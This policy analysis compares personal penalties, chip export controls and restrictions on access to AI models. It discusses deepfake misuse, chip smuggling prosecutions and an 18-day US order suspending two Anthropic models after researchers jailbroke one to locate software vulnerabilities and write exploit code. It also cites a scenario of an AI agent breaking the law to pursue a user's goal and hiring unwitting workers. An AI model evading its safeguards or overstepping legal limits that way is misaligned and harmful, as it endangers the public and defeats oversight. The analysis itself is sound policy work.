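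X restricted the feature in January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and regulators elsewhere threatened action. The pressure on the product worked within weeks, before any executive faced questioning.

Paris prosecutors began investigating X in July 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. They widened the inquiry to cover Grok's sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, and searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. They summoned X's owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews that April. Musk did not attend, and the US Justice Department declined to help the investigators, according to the Wall Street Journal.

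Durov, a French citizen, was in France when police sought him. Musk could stay out of France, and his own government supported him. The Americans who refused to help with the inquiry regard it as an attack on free speech, which is how many Europeans regard US visa bans on campaigners against online hate.

### Why some people are out of reach

The people behind nudify sites and Storm-2139 were protected by anonymity, but it was rarely complete. People who want money, customers or an audience have to deal with others, and those dealings leave evidence, as when Rotondo answered an email, Ding pitched to investors, and members of Storm-2139 gossiped. Someone who makes images for private use leaves much less evidence.

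More investigators can help identify anonymous offenders, but they can't overcome a government's protection. Suppose that police identify 20 of 100 offenders and can act against ten of them, because only half live in countries that will cooperate. If police identified another 20, they could act against 20 people in total if the new group were spread across countries in the same way, but still only ten if the new group all lived in a country that won't cooperate, such as Russia. The second case may be closer to reality for state-backed disinformation, where the best-known figures work for the government that protects them.

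Misuse is harder to trace when people can download the model. When someone misuses a model on a company's servers, as Storm-2139 did, the company can examine its logs and close the account. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves the company no such record, so investigators have to start from the finished image or article. They can still catch someone who publishes it under a traceable account. They are much less likely to catch a careful user who never posts anything, although that person also does less harm.

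AI agents, which can act for long periods without supervision, pose a different problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent that breaks the law while pursuing a lawful goal its user gave it, and another whose user is anonymous. Either agent could hire people through online job platforms to carry out parts of the crime, and some of them would not know they were involved in one.

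The hired workers would often be the easiest people to find, because they turn up in person and receive payment. Krook argues that their liability should depend largely on what they knew, but he would also hold users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. He proposes separate offences for people who deliberately get around an AI system's safeguards. Prosecutors could use such an offence against people like the members of Storm-2139, who advertised what they were doing. It would be of little use against a user nobody can identify, and a courier who collected a package for an agent might then be the only person left to punish.

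## Comparison with controls on chips and models

A government that penalises individuals has to find out who is doing harm. Controls on technology avoid that step by restricting access for everyone, or for everyone in certain countries. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI industry by limiting the chips it can buy, and in June 2026 it briefly applied the same kind of control to two AI models.

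### What Chinese companies may buy

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. As of late 2026, the US still bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. It also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, and its US-person rule stops Americans from helping Chinese factories make these advanced chips.

The main exception is the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from an older generation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved Chinese customers after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. The Commerce Department has considered applications case by case since January 2026. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan through the United States,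 where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports these figures from a House of Representatives committee. The committee highlighted four buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

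In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and withheld approval for large imports. When the first deliveries came in August, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. For much of 2026, therefore, the Chinese government limited H200 sales more than the American government did.

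Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as interim and says it brings much more scrutiny to sales to foreign data centres.

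### Smuggling and the gap in computing power

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025, after the Trump administration tightened the rules.

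The median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is less than a sixth of the number that the Commerce Department approved for export there in the six months to May 2026. If Beijing had let in all the approved chips, American licensing would have supplied China with far more chips than smugglers probably did.

The computing gap is also uncertain. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a small share of the world's machines and counted them by location, so computers that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. He had a reason to present the controls as effective, but even twice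 that number would have been far fewer than the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to export.

Supporters of hardware controls can argue that chips are easier to control than people because chips are physical objects and few companies can design or make the best ones. A smuggler has to buy, hide and ship each chip, whereas a spyware engineer can quickly take their skills to another country. The engineer can also teach others, while a diverted chip adds only its own computing power. Even Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which criticises the export controls, accepts that they appear to limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

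Chatham House argues that export controls on chips will largely fail. Smugglers send chips through third countries, much as brokers and resellers keep spyware moving despite similar controls. Developers can also make up for a lack of chips with more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. And a country can benefit from AI by putting smaller models to good use, even if another country has the best model.

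Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its companies to build a cheaper and more independent industry. They cite the growth of Chinese downloadable models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models, from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. This is good evidence that the controls did not keep Chinese models off the market. It is weaker evidence about the gap in capability, because people also choose models for their price, and it can't show how far Chinese companies would have got with all the chips they wanted.

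Both views may be right. The controls probably reduced the amount of computing power in China, but Chinese companies still produced very good models. With more chips, they could have served more customers and run more experiments.

### Slowing a state and stopping a misuser

Slowing a rival state is a different goal from deterring someone who would misuse AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that China wants a million chips and export controls leave it with 200,000. Companies have to ration them, and work that would have used all million chips may take five times as long. But a military laboratory that needs 5,000 chips would use only 2.5 per cent of the reduced supply, and its government can give it priority, while a criminal might need only eight chips to run a downloaded model.

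A chip control can achieve its purpose and still barely affect the most dangerous users, while hospitals and start-ups with less influence bear the shortage. Personal penalties can frighten a particular supplier, but they would hardly affect China's total computing power. Which approach works better depends on whether the goal is to limit that total or to deter dangerous uses.

### The order of 12 June 2026

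On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, passed requests about subjects such as hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

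At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect at once and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had had access.

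Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports reactions to the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" because the same government was willing to export advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. He added that American attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s had generally failed.

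The department began easing the restrictions after two weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The restrictions on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed in place for four more days.

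On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which ended the licence requirement for foreign staff in the United States as well as for exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

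### From a controlled item to a list of excluded people

Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* files the order under international trade, as an export ban. Yet it applied to people who worked in Anthropic's own offices in California. The order got from the technology to those people in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department treated the AI models as items that need an export licence.
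2. It treated letting someone use a model over the internet as handing over the item.
3. It applied the deemed-export rules to foreign nationals inside the country.

After those steps, the question for each user was which passport they held. What they wanted to do with the model did not matter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the first two steps as new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but the order applied to Canadians too.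 Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

Like other rules based on nationality, the order could not deter anyone, because it cut off a Russian military hacker and a Canadian legal assistant alike. An American criminal would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Officials were trying to contain a flaw quickly, not to deter anyone, and they may have had no time to work out who would exploit it. But an American could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, so an order to suspend the model for everyone would have contained the flaw better.

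Companies may now prepare for another such order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. If they build such checks, the next order might not shut out Americans, and the government would then have less to lose by excluding foreigners.

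The order also threatened the companies' own research, which depends heavily on foreign-born staff. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go back to China. Eighteen days was too short to test his prediction, and the second letter had already exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5.

### Access for vetted users

A middle option is to let only approved people or organisations use the most dangerous capabilities. The company checks who they are and why they need the model, keeps records of what they do with it, and can close their accounts. By early June 2026, about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Later that month, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

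Vetting combines the two approaches. The company controls a technology, but the decision about each user can depend on their work and conduct. Lutnick's letter of 26 June moved toward this by also exempting the foreign employees of trusted partners. A Canadian at an approved electricity company could use Mythos 5, while an unapproved American firm still could not.

An approved user also risks losing access. Suppose access is worth $500,000 a year to a security firm, and one misuse would earn it $100,000. If the AI company would permanently close the firm's account, the firm has reason to refrain when the chance of detection is above 20 per cent, even counting only one year's loss. The chance may be much higher, because the company can read the logs. Its access to the logs also makes account closures more certain than most sanctions on spyware executives.

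Vetting can fail if a careless partner lets an outsider in. Storm-2139, the group that Microsoft sued, used paying customers' access keys. Vetting also favours large organisations, which have compliance departments and contacts in government. An independent researcher who finds software flaws as a hobby may have no way to prove good intentions. And if officials choose the partners, they can reward political friends, a risk that also exists with visa bans and sanctions lists.

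Anthropic takes a less exclusive approach with Fable 5. Anyone may use the model, but a smaller AI system checks each request and diverts those that look dangerous. This restricts uses instead of users, but the filter can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who asks the same question. Chatham House recommends combining several controls, including limits on the computing power available for training, checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what they can ask.

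### Models that anyone can download

Vetting and filtering work only while the model stays on a company's servers. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download it and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order. The order may have influenced the release's timing or advertising, but Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand.

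Chip controls barely affect people who download a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and an ordinary business can rent those chips. Penalties on individuals are also harder to apply when no company has logs of what they did, as when someone makes fake images at home.

Girnus's comparison with encryption fits downloadable models much better than it fits Fable 5. In the 1990s people could copy encryption software and pass it on, so export rules could not contain it. Fable 5's users never received a copy, and the June order took the model away from all of them within hours. A control on the strongest hosted models can therefore delay misuse, but only until a downloadable model can do the same things. For the flaw that prompted the June order, Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 suggest that this had already happened.

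A government could act against the developer who publishes such a model. But Z.ai's staff are mostly beyond the US government's reach, and a threat against American developers would leave the Chinese models available. Carrying out that threat would also punish people for publishing research that many others use lawfully.

### Prosecuting chip smugglers

Controls on hardware also depend on penalties for individuals, because smuggling chips requires people to buy them, lie about their destination and arrange the shipping. In 2025 and 2026, American prosecutors brought a series of cases against people accused of doing this.

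In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China. In November they accused four people of using a sham property company in Florida to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. On 8 December the Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. They allege that the group used dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

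Singapore also charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Tang reports that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that Megaspeed, a local cloud company, sent to Malaysia.

These defendants are more like Peter Williams, who sold American hacking tools to a Russian broker, than like the generals and ministers on sanctions lists. Many lived and had businesses in the United States, so prosecutors could arrest them. The Chinese customers who ordered the chips mostly stayed out of reach.

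The profits are large, however. A middleman who kept 5 per cent of $160 million would make $8 million. If caught, he would lose that money and ten years of lawful pay at $400,000 a year, or $4 million. Before counting the loss of liberty, he would still come out ahead on average if the chance of being caught were below 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or about 67 per cent. Small traders with thinner margins are much easier to deter, so prosecutions may concentrate the trade among large ones.

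Policy changes also weaken the threat. On the day the Justice Department announced the Houston case, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Exporting the chip without a licence remained a crime, but a smuggler could reasonably wonder how much the government still cared.

The Megaspeed case illustrates how slowly officials may act when diplomacy is at stake. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about two weeks after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It also listed six linked firms. The department cited a "significant risk" of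 diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026), so it did not have to prove that diversion had happened. Megaspeed says that it complies with the law. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation.

Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Straits Times reports that the administration had also held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, and had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Controls on technology are therefore as subject to political bargaining as the sanctions on a Brazilian judge or a Venezuelan politician.

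### The two approaches on the same criteria

Model controls have a column of their own because their effects differ so much from those of chip controls.

| Criterion | Penalties on individuals | Controls on chips | Controls on access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for a sanction, often years for a conviction | Rules can apply at once, but shortages build up over years | Hours |
| Reach | People with money, travel or family within the government's power | Anyone who needs many advanced chips | Anyone who uses a company's servers |
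| Cost of evasion | A front company, a new bank or a move abroad | Smuggling, rented computers or home-made chips | A stolen account or a downloadable model |
| Harm to bystanders | Relatives, namesakes and people wrongly listed | Lawful users in the restricted country | Potentially every user |
| Reversibility | Quick on paper, but banks and employers may stay wary | Sales can resume, but customers may have found other suppliers | Access can return in a day, though trust may not |
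| Quality of evidence | A few cases with mixed causes | Good figures on licences, poor ones on smuggling and effects | One order that lasted 18 days |

Model controls have a clear advantage in an emergency, when speed matters most. No sanction on a person could have closed a jailbreak within hours. But the speed of the June order made it less accurate, since officials acted on one report and reversed the order within three weeks.

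Well-aimed penalties on individuals harm bystanders least. The US sanctioned seven people over the Predator spyware, and few other people lost anything. The June order disrupted an enormous number of people's work over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, exposed no dangerous ability. Chip controls fall between the two. They deprive Chinese universities and hospitals of computing power, although a hospital that needs only a few chips may be able to rent them.

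China can get around chip controls by spending billions on its own chip industry, and it has now turned away American chips to protect that investment. A spyware founder can get around sanctions on a company by registering a new one for a few thousand euros, but that does not remove the founder's own name from a sanctions list.

Controls that are easy to reverse can still have lasting effects. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but foreign governments had seen that Washington could switch it off. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect them to turn to downloadable models, including Chinese ones. Nvidia may find fewer Chinese buyers if it resumes shipments, because Beijing has promoted domestic chips in the meantime.

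The evidence is poor for controls on chips, models and individuals, for different reasons. Researchers can estimate how much computing power a chip control removed by counting chips, but they have no way to count the people who turned down a job because they feared a sanction. Even for chips, nobody has measured how much the loss of computing power improved safety.

### A spyware vendor, a military laboratory and an anonymous criminal

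Chip controls would do little to stop a spyware vendor, because ordinary computers are enough for most of its work. Personal penalties target the skilled staff, exploits, customers and banking that it depends on. However, Intellexa continued to sell after the US sanctioned its founder, and NSO Group survived penalties on the company alone. Access to models is becoming more important, because a vendor could use a model that finds software flaws to replace some of the exploits it now buys. Project Glasswing keeps the strongest such model away from these vendors for as long as its partners are honest and downloadable models are weaker. A government would do best to combine personal penalties on owners and brokers with vetted access to models, and it has little reason to restrict chips for this purpose.

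Personal penalties have almost no effect on a military AI laboratory in China, because its staff expect to stay in the country and Beijing already controls whether they may travel. Chip controls restrict something the laboratory needs, but *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that even institutions on American blacklists have obtained Nvidia chips. The controls can raise the laboratory's costs and force its government to choose between projects, but they are very unlikely to deprive a favoured laboratory of computers. Its suppliers outside China, such as a server trader in Singapore or a shipping agent in Texas, are the easiest people to deter. For them, chip controls and personal penalties support each other, because the controls make the sale a crime and the prosecutions give the supplier a reason to refuse it.

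Chip controls and financial sanctions do little against an anonymous criminal, who needs neither a large stock of chips nor a bank that checks American sanctions lists. Identifying the person is the main difficulty, so a personal penalty comes last, if at all. Controls on hosted models are more useful because the company can refuse a request without knowing who sent it. Neither these controls nor personal penalties can reach a criminal who works quietly with a downloaded model, so defenders can only make the targets harder to attack.
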